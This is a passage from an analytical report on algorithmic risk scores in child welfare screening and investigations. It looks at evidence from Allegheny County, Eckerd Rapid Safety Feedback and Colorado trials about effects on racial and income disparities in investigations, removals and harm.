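The 2019 evaluation gives more reason for concern. Between January 2015 and July 2016, the share of referred Black children whom screeners sent for investigation fell by 0.67 percentage points a month. The share for white children fell by 0.22 points a month, which was not statistically significant. On these fitted trends, the racial gap was about 13 points at the start of 2015 and about 5 points just before the tool was introduced. Afterward, both rates were flat and the gap averaged 7.4 points. That is an improvement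 on the 9.4-point average for the whole earlier period, but a setback from the last months before the tool.

A trend that steep couldn't have continued for long, and a line fitted to 19 noisy months may exaggerate it. The newer study's longer history is a fair reason to give the trend less weight. But something was shrinking the gap before August 2016, and nobody has identified it. The best evidence that the tool contributed is that the gap narrowed most among high-scoring referrals and stayed narrower there. The overall estimate of 3.3 points is much less certain.

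The county made other changes when it introduced the tool, which its own documents and the 2019 evaluation both describe. They included the new rules on field screens and a larger role for call screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors and now recommended a decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the tool's introduction was unrelated to any other change in how the county screened or investigated referrals.

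The field-screen rules could have affected the racial gap because Black referrals tend to include more young children. Adjusting for children's ages doesn't rule this out, because in 2016 the county changed how it treated children of a given age. The new role for screeners could have widened or narrowed the gap. Neither change obviously explains why the gap narrowed most at the highest scores, which again suggests that the high-risk protocol contributed.

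### From investigations to removals

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a second method. They used abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, as a control group. If the racial gap in removals had narrowed after both neglect and abuse referrals, the cause would probably be something other than the tool. The method subtracts one change from the other:

effect = change in the gap after neglect referrals − change in the gap after abuse referrals

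From 2015 to 2019, the gap narrowed by 1.8 points after neglect referrals and by 0.1 points after abuse referrals. The difference of 1.7 points equals 48% of the earlier gap. The comparison starts in 2015 because the county had deleted older abuse records. The estimate is imprecise because the data include only 13,925 abuse referrals, and its 95% interval just includes zero. The estimate from neglect referrals alone is more precise but relies more heavily on the assumption of parallel trends.

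Comparing neglect referrals with abuse referrals can rule out causes that affected the whole agency, such as a general effort by investigators to remove fewer Black children, but not causes specific to neglect. For example, the field-screen rules applied only to neglect referrals, so the comparison doesn't remove their effect.

There is also a question of size. Screeners investigated 44.4% of the neglect referrals, and within three months a child had been removed in 9.2% of the investigated referrals and 5.4% of all referrals. By subtraction, the rate among the referrals that screeners closed was about 2.4%. An average investigation therefore goes with a 6.8-point higher chance of removal. Closing 3.3 points of the screening gap would, at that rate, close about 0.2 points of the removal gap:

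0.033 × 6.8 ≈ 0.2

The estimated fall in the removal gap, 1.7 points, is about eight times the 0.2 points expected from changes in the number of investigations alone. For those changes to explain the whole fall, about half of the investigations that the tool added or prevented would have had to be ones that end in removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool changed which families screeners investigate, and they find the fall concentrated among the highest scores, where removals are most common. That could explain much more than 0.2 points, but I doubt it explains all 1.7, so I would treat the 48% as an upper-end estimate of the tool's effect.

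In a June 2023 draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues reported a larger fall of 3 points, or 70% of the gap, but only among referrals that screeners had sent for investigation. That comparison can mislead because if screeners close more low-risk referrals about white families, the removal rate among investigated white families rises even though no additional white child enters care. In the 2026 version, they count removals after all referrals, which avoids the problem. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services used the 2023 draft's approach in its April 2024 research review and gave the reduction as 73%.

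The county's evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, later compared the period before any tool with the year from October 2019, when screeners were using a later version, in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). Among children whom the county investigated for neglect, removals within 180 days fell from 8.7% to 5.0% for Black children and from 7.3% to 5.9% for white children. The remaining difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) describes this as "suggestive evidence" that the racial difference in removals had disappeared.

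This evidence is weaker than it sounds because more than three years separate the two periods, and the second includes the first months of the pandemic. Removals also fell by a third after both abuse and neglect referrals, which suggests a common cause. The evaluators say they can't separate the tool's effects from those of the other policy changes or COVID-19.

### Fewer Black families or more white ones

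A racial gap can close because an agency intervenes less in Black families or because it intervenes more in white ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, argued after the 2019 evaluation that Allegheny had intervened more in white families. It said the remedy should be "treating black families more like white families, not the other way around".

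The evaluation's unadjusted figures make it possible to check. The last row of the table multiplies the first two.

| Share of children referred for neglect | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 43.7% | 42.9% | 53.1% | 50.3% |
| Further action or new referral, among those screened in | 39.3% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Screened in, with further action or new referral | 17.2% | 19.9% | 25.1% | 23.9% |

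Screeners investigated a slightly smaller share of referred white children after the tool was introduced, and the share of Black children fell more. But investigations of white children led to further action more often than before. In the last row, the gap shrinks from 7.9 points to 4.0, and about 70% of the narrowing comes from the increase among white children. NCCPR is therefore right about what happened after an investigation, but wrong if its objection is meant to cover the decision to investigate.

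In the 2026 study's unadjusted figures for 2015 to 2019, the removal rate after neglect referrals fell by 1.4 percentage points for Black children and rose by 0.5 points for white children. The drop in the Black rate accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing of the racial gap. The white rate also rose by 0.5 points after abuse referrals, where the score played no part, so the tool probably didn't cause the increase after neglect referrals.

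The average does not show that screeners investigated more of the highest-scoring white referrals than before. This increase fits the evaluators' finding that investigations of white children more often led to further action. It helped those families if their children were in danger that screeners had been missing. In that case, treating the earlier investigation rate for white families as the right one would have meant continuing to miss the danger. If the investigations brought only fear and surveillance, the smaller racial gap does little to make up for that harm.

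NCCPR also argues that the gain in accuracy may be self-fulfilling, because investigators know that a well-publicised algorithm helped send them to the home, even though they don't see the score. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why further action became more common only for white children. NCCPR also notes that removals in the county, usually about 1,000 a year, rose to 1,200 in 2017 and fell back to 1,019 in 2018. The 2019 evaluation doesn't discuss this rise. Comparing Black and white trends can't show whether the tool caused it, because a tool that increased removals equally for both groups would leave the gap unchanged.

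### Judging screeners by later removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues also argue that the tool made both Black and white children better off. A false negative, in their analysis, is a referral that screeners closed but that was followed by a child entering foster care within six months. A false positive is a referral that screeners sent for investigation but that led to no child entering care in that time. They report both errors as shares of all neglect referrals.

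| Error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| False positive, judged by removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positive, judged by confirmation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All errors became less common in both groups. False positives after abuse referrals became more common over the same years, so a general trend in the agency doesn't seem to explain the improvement. False negatives fell among the highest-scoring referrals, as the county intended.

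I don't think these figures support a conclusion about children's welfare, for three reasons. The first is that the tool predicts removal, so if screeners follow its score, their decisions will better match later removals whether or not those removals were justified. Rittenhouse and colleagues assume that courts remove only children who have been maltreated. They accept that courts sometimes remove children who haven't been, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. That argument supports the comparison over time, but it doesn't show that the removals helped the children, and the Michigan evidence of unequal removals is a reason to be careful about treating removals as correct.

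Second, a successful investigation can count as an error. Suppose an investigator visits the hungry seven-year-old, finds that the family has lost its food benefits and gets them restored. Because the child stays at home, the referral is a false positive when judged by removal. By that measure, false positives rose among the highest-scoring referrals, which could mean either more help of this kind or more needless intrusion. Using confirmation instead solves part of the problem, and false positives then fell at every level of risk, but the agency also decides what to confirm.

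Third, these are shares of all referrals, so false positives tend to fall whenever screeners investigate fewer families, even if they are no better at choosing which ones to investigate. Screeners did investigate fewer Black families. A measure of harm from outside the agency, such as hospital injuries, would be a better test, but neither team used one in its before-and-after comparison.

### The developers as evaluators

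Two of the 2026 study's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose these ties in the paper, along with their interests in Social Data Analytics Ltd, a data consulting company. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, reports no such ties, and according to the 2023 draft, nobody commissioned the analysis. But the county's 2023 summary listed that draft among "other independent studies", which is not a fair description of work by the tool's developers.

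None of this makes the estimates wrong. The study was peer reviewed, and its authors report the rebound in the screening gap and the disparities that remain. The published effect on removals is also smaller than the one in their draft. Their interest could matter in choices that reasonable researchers would make differently, such as how far back to start the comparison or whether to use removal as a measure of welfare. The starting date affects the answer, as the 2015–16 trend shows. Other researchers can apply to the county for the same data, and the most useful new analysis would allow for separate Black and white trends before August 2016.

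The county paid the 2019 evaluators too, but it had not hired them to build anything. They reported that accuracy gains faded and that Black children saw no lasting gain, both unfavorable findings for the county. I trust their account of what changed more than either team's account of why it changed.

### What the comparisons leave out about class

Neither team reports whether the gap between poor and better-off families grew or shrank. The 2019 evaluators knew the poverty rate in most households' zip codes but used it only to adjust their other results. Rittenhouse and colleagues have no measure of income. Many of the allegations in their data describe conditions that resemble poverty. Inadequate physical care appears in 29% of neglect referrals, and a missing or inadequate home in 11%, but the team doesn't compare those referrals with others.

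The results by race can't substitute for the missing results by class. If the additional high-scoring white families whom screeners investigated were mostly poor, the tool could have narrowed the racial gap while widening the class gap. Researchers might be able to check this with the county's linked records of public benefits.

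## Scores used during investigations in 121 counties

Investigators account for most of Michigan's Black–white gap in foster care placement. Open-case tools, which score children during an investigation, could therefore narrow or widen such a gap more than the AFST can. The largest study of these tools, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann 2024), concludes that they reduced confirmed maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but increased it among poor children. The evidence for both effects is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

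### What happens after a flag

The most widely used open-case tool, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, grew out of a run of child deaths in Hillsborough County, Florida. Nine children there died from maltreatment between 2009 and 2011, all of them under three and all but one in a family with an open case. The state brought in Eckerd, whose staff studied the nine deaths and about 1,500 open cases. They found that the fatal cases tended to share certain features, such as young parents, a parent's unmarried partner in the home, and a history of drug use or domestic violence. Lindert (2016), in *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*, testimony to Congress from Eckerd's quality director, sets out the process that the county adopted in January 2013:

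1. Software scans the agency's records every day for children whose cases resemble the earlier deaths.
2. A reviewer from outside the case reads the file, using a list of questions about the quality of the casework.
3. If the answers raise concerns, the reviewer meets the caseworker and supervisor the same day. They may agree on more home visits, a better safety plan or particular services.
4. The reviewer follows up until the risk factors are gone, the case closes or the child turns three. The agency removes the child "if necessary".

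Other states adapted the tool for investigations. In the version that Eiermann describes, the model predicts whether a child will have another official finding of maltreatment within 12 months and flags every child whose estimated chance is above 50%. The caseworker then reviews the findings from the home visits and can ask for more information. A supervisor separately reads the file and may consult the caseworker before they decide whether to confirm maltreatment. Like the AFST, this version predicts a decision by the agency, so its target can reflect the agency's habits.

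Suppose the hungry seven-year-old's family is under investigation in one of these states. The investigator has found a nearly empty kitchen and is inclined to close the case, but the child has a score of 55% based on the family's history. The supervisor reads the file, notices two earlier neglect reports and sends the investigator back. The second visit might uncover real danger, or it might get the family's food benefits restored. It might also lead to a finding of neglect in an ambiguous case only because someone looked at a poor household twice.

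A long family record makes a flag more likely, and it can count again when the case is reviewed. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Rapid Safety Feedback & Secondary Case Review Instrument*, a form for reviewing investigations of children under four in 2019–20, begins with how the investigator assessed earlier reports, earlier services and criminal history. The reviewer checks whether the investigator gave that history enough weight.

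Little is known about which children get flagged. In a 2021 records request, *Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback aggregate data*, the journalist Todd Feathers asked Ohio for the number of children at each risk level by race, gender and disability. The state replied that the model had not used any of those characteristics during its ten months in operation, and that the state had no counts of children by risk level. Without such counts, nobody can tell whether other features acted as proxies for race.

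Lindert told Congress that no child in the population Eckerd served in Hillsborough had died from maltreatment in the three years after the program began. Richard Wexler, who heads NCCPR, objected that the county had also hired more caseworkers and that Florida had changed its guidance on which deaths to label as maltreatment, according to Route Fifty's *Saving children, one algorithm at a time*. Deaths were also likely to fall without any intervention, because Florida acted in response to an unusually high number of them in the county.

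### A million investigations before and after adoption

Eiermann used federal records of 1,028,074 investigations in 121 counties across eight states: Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, New Hampshire, New York and Oklahoma. All but five of the counties used Eckerd's tool. The federal data omit the names of counties with fewer than 1,000 reports a year, so the study leaves out most of the 335 counties that had open-case scores. Its results may not apply to rural areas.

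The main comparison sets the 12 months after each county adopted its tool against the 12 months before. Eiermann matched each later investigation to earlier ones in the same county involving a child of the same race and gender, with the same type of allegation and the same history of confirmed maltreatment. The matches were also close on age and month of report. A logistic regression then estimated each child's chance of a confirmation with and without the tool, allowing for a steady trend over time and for changes in local poverty, agency funding and the share of children investigated. The effect is

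average of [P(confirmed | tool, child's features) − P(confirmed | no tool, same features)]

across the children investigated after adoption.

The families investigated in the two years were already similar, and matching reduced the largest difference between them from 0.033 to 0.004 standard deviations. But matching can't remove the effect of anything else that changed in the county at the time. Eiermann left out counties that never adopted a tool because they differed from the others in too many ways, so the study has no untreated comparison group. Counties that adopted later could have served as a comparison group for earlier adopters until they adopted a tool themselves.

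The study relies partly on a placebo test. The test moves every adoption date back a year, to a time when no tool was in use, and repeats the analysis. Any apparent effect in that year must come from something other than the tool. The table gives the results for confirmations in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, assuming that errors for different groups are independent.

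| Change in confirmation rate | Main result | Only children with complete records | Months 3–10 after adoption | Placebo year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | −0.8 (0.2) | −0.7 (0.2) | −0.8 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.2) |
| White | −0.5 (0.3) | −0.6 (0.3) | +1.0 (0.5) | −0.3 (0.3) |
| Black | −0.8 (0.3) | −0.7 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.6) | +0.5 (0.4) |
| Hispanic | −1.2 (0.4) | −0.9 (0.4) | −1.2 (0.6) | +1.3 (0.6) |
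| Black minus white | −0.3 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.5) | −1.0 (0.8) | +0.8 (0.5) |
| Hispanic minus white | −0.7 (0.5) | −0.3 (0.5) | −2.2 (0.8) | +1.6 (0.7) |

The overall fall of 0.8 percentage points is about 4% of the national confirmation rate, which was 19.5% of investigations in 2019. It passes the placebo test and a regression discontinuity check, which looks for a sudden change at the adoption date using only the weeks on either side. Confirmations dropped at that date whether Eiermann used eight weeks of data or 27, or left out the weeks closest to it. This is good evidence that something changed when the tools arrived. But states usually chose the adoption date for all their counties at once, so the 121 counties provide far fewer than 121 separate tests, and a policy change in one large state could affect the result.

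The flags alone also seem unlikely to have produced the fall in confirmations. Eckerd said that its tool identified 4,100 cases in Illinois, less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it analysed over two years. In the counties that used this tool, the confirmation rate fell by 0.5 percentage points. If only flagged children were affected and the Illinois share was typical, their confirmation rate would have had to fall by about 18 percentage points, even though a flag is supposed to bring closer scrutiny.

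The same problem is worse in the five New York counties with a different tool, where confirmations fell by 1.6 points. New York City now uses its model to choose about 6% of investigations for review. If reviews at that share accounted for the whole drop, confirmations among the reviewed cases would have to fall by about 27 points.

Most of the decline therefore probably came from children whom the tools did not flag. A low score, or no flag, may have reassured workers about borderline cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) offers mixed support for this, since caseworkers paid attention to very low and very high scores but rarely changed their decisions to match. New training or the extra reviewers could also have changed how whole offices worked. The 121-county study measures the combined effect of the score, training and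 reviewers, so it can't isolate the effect of the score.

### Did the racial gaps narrow?

Eiermann's case that the tools helped Black children relative to white children rests on the fact that the fall was statistically significant for Black children and not for white children. That is a weak basis, because one result can fall just inside the usual cut-off for significance and another just outside it when the two are almost the same. The relevant test is on the difference between them:

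difference = −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3 points

standard error = √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.4 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 1.1 points to a widening of 0.5. The data are therefore compatible with no racial difference in the tools' effect. (The two errors may be correlated because the children live in the same counties, which would make the interval narrower, but the correlation would have to be almost 0.9 for the difference to become significant.)

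The results in the other columns don't support the claim either. Race was missing for 12.6% of children in 2019, and Eiermann filled in most of the gaps with estimates. Without those children, the Black–white difference is only 0.1 points. The difference is 1 point in months 3 to 10, a period chosen to allow for slow starts, but that is because the confirmation rate rises for white children while staying the same for Black children.

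The evidence looks better for Hispanic children, whose confirmation rate fell in all three versions of the analysis. In months 3 to 10, the difference from white children is statistically significant. But the placebo year casts serious doubt on this result. Hispanic children's confirmations rose by 1.3 points in the year before the tools arrived and fell by 1.2 points in the year after, roughly returning to their earlier level. Eiermann notes that the placebo effect has the opposite sign to the main result. That rules out a steady decline, but a temporary rise that faded by itself would produce the same pattern.

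Even a real difference of 0.3 points would be small. According to Eiermann, Black children in 2019 were 1.9 times as likely as white children to be investigated and 1.7 times as likely to have maltreatment confirmed. If both groups started at the national confirmation rate, the ratio for confirmed maltreatment would fall from 1.70 to about 1.67 under the main estimates.

Those two ratios imply that investigated Black children were already slightly less likely than investigated white children to have maltreatment confirmed (1.7/1.9 ≈ 0.9). A larger fall for Black children would therefore narrow the gap in the population but widen the difference among investigated children. Whether it reduced an unwarranted disparity depends on how much danger the children in each group were in, which the study does not measure.

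### Did the gap between poor and better-off families widen?

The claim about class comes from a separate analysis by risk. Eckerd's scores are proprietary, so Eiermann built a substitute. Eiermann matched each of the 121 counties with a similar county that had no tool, then used the matched counties' records to tune a LASSO model. The model predicts another confirmation of maltreatment within 12 months from the child's age, gender and maltreatment history. Eiermann then sorted the investigations into ten equal groups by predicted risk and estimated the effect of the tool's adoption in each group.

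In the riskiest group, confirmations rose by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.5). They fell by 1.3 points in the second-lowest-risk group and by a non-significant 0.7 points in the lowest. Eiermann also marks a rise of 0.7 points in the second-riskiest group as significant, but with a standard error of 0.4 points, it could be due to chance. Changes in the other six groups were not significant. Children in the riskiest group were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family receiving public assistance, such as food stamps or Medicaid, and 2.2 times as likely as children in the lowest-risk group. Eiermann concludes that the tools divided families by class.

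This result warrants caution because the riskiest tenth is more than three times as large as the share of cases Eckerd reported identifying in Illinois, and the real tool used information the substitute didn't have, such as drug use. So many children in the top group may never have been flagged.

The ten estimates are also inconsistent with the overall one. The groups are equal in size, so the estimates should average close to the overall fall of 0.8 points, but they average a rise of about 0.3 points. Eiermann matched children separately within each group, which may explain some of the discrepancy. If the remaining error affects every group equally, correcting it would cut the rise in the top group to about one point, which would no longer be clearly different from zero. The difference between the top and bottom groups would still be 2.8 points.

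A third difficulty is that one of the substitute model's strongest predictors, which Eiermann describes as having neglect confirmed by the agency, may include the investigation being scored. If it does, the model sorted children partly by the outcome that the study was trying to explain, and the results by risk group could be badly misleading. The description of the inputs as the child's "prior maltreatment history" suggests that the predictor covers only earlier investigations, which would not cause this problem.

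Even if the 2.1 points are right, getting from risk to class takes another step. Suppose that 40% of investigated families receive public assistance. In the top group the share would be 56%, so 14% of all families on assistance would be in that group, compared with 7.3% of other families. If confirmations rose by 2.1 points for everyone in the group, the average effect would be

families on assistance: 0.14 × 2.1 ≈ 0.29 points

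other families: 0.073 × 2.1 ≈ 0.15 points

The class gap would widen by about 0.14 points, which is less than the estimated narrowing of the Black–white gap. It would widen by about half a point if the whole increase fell on families receiving assistance, and narrow by about a third of a point if it all fell on other families. The study doesn't report which happened.

A direct test looks possible because the federal records include public assistance, which Eiermann used to describe the risk groups. The same matching could estimate separate effects for families that do and don't receive it. Until someone does this, the finding is a reason to suspect that open-case tools increase intervention among some poor families, particularly those with long agency histories, because past contact and neglect reports are closely tied to poverty. But it doesn't establish that the tools widened the class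 gap.

### Whether the reviews prevented later harm

More confirmations among high-risk children could be worthwhile if they led to help that kept the children safe. Eiermann found no sign that they did. Children investigated after counties adopted the tools were 1.3 points more likely to have another confirmation within a year. The placebo year shows the same rise, so the tools probably didn't cause it, but they didn't reverse it.

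A study of one statewide rollout of Eckerd's tool also found no benefit. *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (Parker and colleagues, 2022) compared high-risk children whose cases received the extra review and coaching with high-risk children whose cases received the usual care. The odds ratio for severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect within 12 months of the earlier investigation was 1.05, which is best read as no difference. If 10% of children under usual care had suffered such maltreatment, the figure with the extra review would be 10.4%. The researchers suggest that a year may be too long a period over which to expect results from a process designed to improve a single investigation. That is fair, but the tool was meant to prevent repeated severe harm, and several states have since dropped it.

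Haim and Vaithianathan cite this study for a different finding, that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties of the state while disparities decreased in others. But the abstract by Parker and colleagues reports no results by county, race or class. The tool also scores families already under investigation, as Haim and Vaithianathan note, so it can't directly change which families the agency investigates. Their summary is therefore poor evidence that the tool's effect on disparities varied within the state.

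Eiermann estimated a separate effect for each county. The effects varied, but with no clear relation to population, workload, poverty, income, minority share or agency funding. Eiermann suspects that local offices used the scores differently, but some of the variation must be chance. The average county had about 8,500 investigations, half of them before it adopted the scores. With a confirmation rate near 19.5%, random variation alone would give the county estimates a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the overall effect.

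### From confirmation to placement

The study doesn't cover foster care placement. The federal investigation files record placements unevenly. They can be linked to the foster care files, but if a child had more than one investigation, as about 13% of investigated children did in 2019, the linked data don't show which investigation led to a placement.

The results for confirmations are a poor guide to placements. Many children with confirmed maltreatment stay at home, and the cases in which a flag changes the decision to confirm are likely to be borderline ones, where removal is less common, so any effect on placement would be smaller. But a flag can also affect removal without changing whether the agency confirms maltreatment. When the reviewer, caseworker and supervisor meet, they might agree on a safety plan that lets the child stay at home, or they might decide to go to court. So even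 the direction of the effect on placement is unknown, for poor families as well as for Black and Hispanic ones.

Researchers could link placements for children who had only one investigation. That would cover most children but leave out families the agency investigates repeatedly, which are the families the tool is designed to find.

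## Randomised and natural experiments with screening scores

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a risk score from everything else that changes when an agency adopts one. Researchers have run trials of screening scores in two Colorado counties. A third study used a technical limit that hid the scores from afternoon teams in a large western county. None of the three can show whether screening scores change foster care placement. A trial of scores shown during investigations found that they led to more of the highest-scoring children entering care. The clearest result on race is that teams in one Colorado county investigated fewer low-scoring Black children when they could see the score, but this result is based on very few families.

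### A trial in a large Colorado county

The February 2026 version of *Better Together?* reports a trial that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The county is 92% white, and its median household income is about 15% above the national average.

Teams, rather than individual screeners, make the screening decisions there. If the teacher of the hungry seven-year-old had called this county, about five workers would have met the next weekday morning, read the call aloud and looked up the family's history. One of them, usually the supervisor, would then have opened the tool. For roughly half of the families, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest score most prominently. For the other families, it showed no score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to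 do.

The group that built the AFST also built this model, which likewise predicts removal within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), it also used public benefits records, such as food stamps. It left out race and had no information about the current allegation. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but didn't require it, and there was no default like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. Teams wrote down a score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they could see one.

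The software assigned each household to a group at its first report and kept it in that group for any later reports. Early in the trial, a coding error overwrote some assignments. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 affected children, as well as larger groups such as children whose siblings were already in the trial. That left 4,681 of the 6,852 children first scored during the trial. The two groups had similar agency and hospital histories, so the randomisation seems to have worked despite the error.

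### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, so their main outcomes don't depend on the agency's decisions. Counting from 30 days after the referral, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, an average of 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase, so this result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

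An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 29%. The current version excludes 544 children, included in an earlier draft, whose teams never opened the tool. Excluding children who could not have benefited should make the effect look larger, so it is unlikely to explain the current version's lower figure.

The main outcome is an index of six kinds of hospital visit that often go with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components fell, though none significantly at the 5% level. According to the AEA RCT Registry, Grimon and Mills specified their hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They did not specify an index in advance, and the registration lists dozens of other primary outcomes. The trial therefore offers moderately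 good evidence that the score protected some children, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, but the score seems to have changed which families they chose. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, those in the group with scores later had 0.06 standard deviations less harm on the index. Investigators also found injuries on more of the children they visited, an increase of five percentage points from 6%. Yet teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Grimon and Mills think the score drew attention to each family's history and freed workers to consider what the new allegation added to it.

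The registration also listed removals as a primary outcome. In the group without scores, 3.5% of children entered foster care. The rate was 0.3 percentage points higher in the group with scores, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so the scores could have reduced removals by as much as a third or increased them by as much as almost half.

A much larger trial would be needed to narrow this down. Suppose researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, from 3.5% to about 3.0%. Treating siblings as independent, the number of children needed in each group is

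n = 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.00525² ≈ 19,000

or about 38,000 altogether, eight times as many as in this trial. A comparison by race would need more still. The sample included only 170 Black children, about six of whom would have entered care at the overall rate.

### Low-scoring Black children

Without the score, teams investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was widest among children with below-median scores, where teams investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of others. (This gap is 60 points in the paper's text but 43 in its regression results.) When teams could see the scores, the gap among low-scoring children almost disappeared. Among children with above-median scores, it stayed at about 11 points.

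This result best supports the claim that a score can correct biased screening. In Gillis and colleagues' simplest model, a score that ignores race leaves a mistaken racial gap in place. But if workers wrongly assume that Black families have more troubling histories, even a race-blind score could correct that assumption, because a low score would show a team that the family's record contains little cause for concern.

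The result is also fragile. Across all score levels, the estimated fall in the gap for Black children was 13 points and not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis, which uses the full 1–20 score instead of splitting it at the median, was not significant either. Some of the groups they compared had as few as 23 Black children. Since the average referral names 2.2 children and siblings usually share a decision, that could mean only about ten families, in which case a different decision for one family would change the rate by about ten percentage points.

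Missing data make the size of the racial gap harder to judge. Race was unknown for 29% of the children, and the main analysis counts them as white. Teams seldom investigated these children. When teams did not see the scores, they investigated 42% of low-scoring children recorded as a race other than Black, but about 13% of low-scoring children who were either Black or of unknown race, most of whom were of unknown race. Workers often learn a child's race only when they meet the family, which probably explains the difference. Counting the unknown children as white therefore lowers the investigation rate for white children and makes the racial gap look larger.

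The table shows how the estimate changes with the way Grimon and Mills classify race. The final column is the sum of the two before it.

| Low-scoring children, by treatment of race data | Gap without score | Change with score | Gap with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown race counted as white | +43 points | −40 points | +2 points |
| Children of unknown race left out | +24 points | −42 points | −18 points |
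| Race from hospital records added | +26 points | −22 points | +4 points |

The gap shrinks or reverses in every version, which is some reason to believe the direction of the effect. But the change in the last row is not significant, and in the second row teams with the score investigated Black children less often than other children. The trial did not detect a rise in harm among low-scoring Black children, although it was too small to rule one out.

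### Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity and income

Grimon and Mills also report that the score at least halved the gaps in hospital-recorded harm between disadvantaged children and others, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations of the harm index and uses receipt of food stamps as the measure of low income.

| Group compared with other children | Gap without score | Change with score | Reduction | p-value |
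|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.38 | −0.23 | 62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 0.18 | −0.15 | 82% | 0.16 |
| Low income | 0.11 | −0.06 | 55% | 0.17 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported that these changes were jointly highly significant, but that result came from a software error, which the current version corrects. Grimon and Mills now argue that the results are still informative in a Bayesian sense. They start by assuming that the score was equally likely to have changed each gap by any amount from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, then update that assumption with the trial's data. Because the starting assumption is so flat, the probability that a gap widened is roughly half the p-value for its change, or about 8% for Hispanic children, 9% for low-income children and 27% for Black children.

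The figures for Hispanic and low-income children are mildly encouraging. The figure for Black children is weak evidence because they made up only 4% of the sample. All of these figures measure gaps in injuries and other hospital visits. A narrower gap in harm is good for children, but it doesn't show that the agency investigated or removed them more equally.

### What the algorithm would have done alone

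State law requires teams to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, so the trial couldn't include a group in which the score alone determined which children were investigated. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the effects of such a rule. They took the children whose teams weren't shown the score, ranked them by it, and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30%.

Under this rule, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did. The gaps by race, ethnicity and income would all have been larger than with teams that could see the score, though some differences are imprecisely estimated. The teams' own decisions showed no significant gap by ethnicity or income, even without the tool. The score ranked Hispanic and low-income children as higher risk than the teams did, and the teams did not follow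 that ranking.

This estimate of the gaps needs only two assumptions, that the number of investigations stays the same and that the highest scores come first. Estimating the harm to children needs more. If the workers and the rule would have made the same decision about a child, Grimon and Mills used what happened. If the workers investigated a child whom the rule would have skipped, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favors the algorithm. If the rule would have investigated a child whom the workers skipped, they estimated the harm as

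harm under the rule = max(y − R, H)

where y is the child's actual score on the harm index, R is an assumed benefit of investigation and H is the lowest possible value of the index. They repeated this for a range of values of R.

Even with these favorable assumptions, the rule would do better than teams that could see the score only if an investigation reduced harm by more than a full standard deviation. That would be a very large benefit, since children who entered foster care during the trial differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation.

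No US agency described so far lets a score decide alone, so a default like Allegheny's is the more realistic alternative. Among children who scored 20 but whose referrals were closed by teams that could not see the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Among those whose referrals were closed by teams that could see it, later harm was 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). Grimon and Mills conclude that a mandatory investigation for high scores would have added little once teams could see the score. This may not hold in Allegheny, where individual screeners and supervisors decide and the default applies to a much larger Black population.

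### The Douglas County trial

The other Colorado trial, in Douglas County, gives much less information about disparities. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it in a paper on whether seeing the score changes which families caseworkers investigate, listed in an American Economic Association conference programme. Grimon and Mills report that teams with the score spent slightly less time on each discussion and changed their investigation rates somewhat. The trial was too small to detect effects on what happened to the children afterwards.

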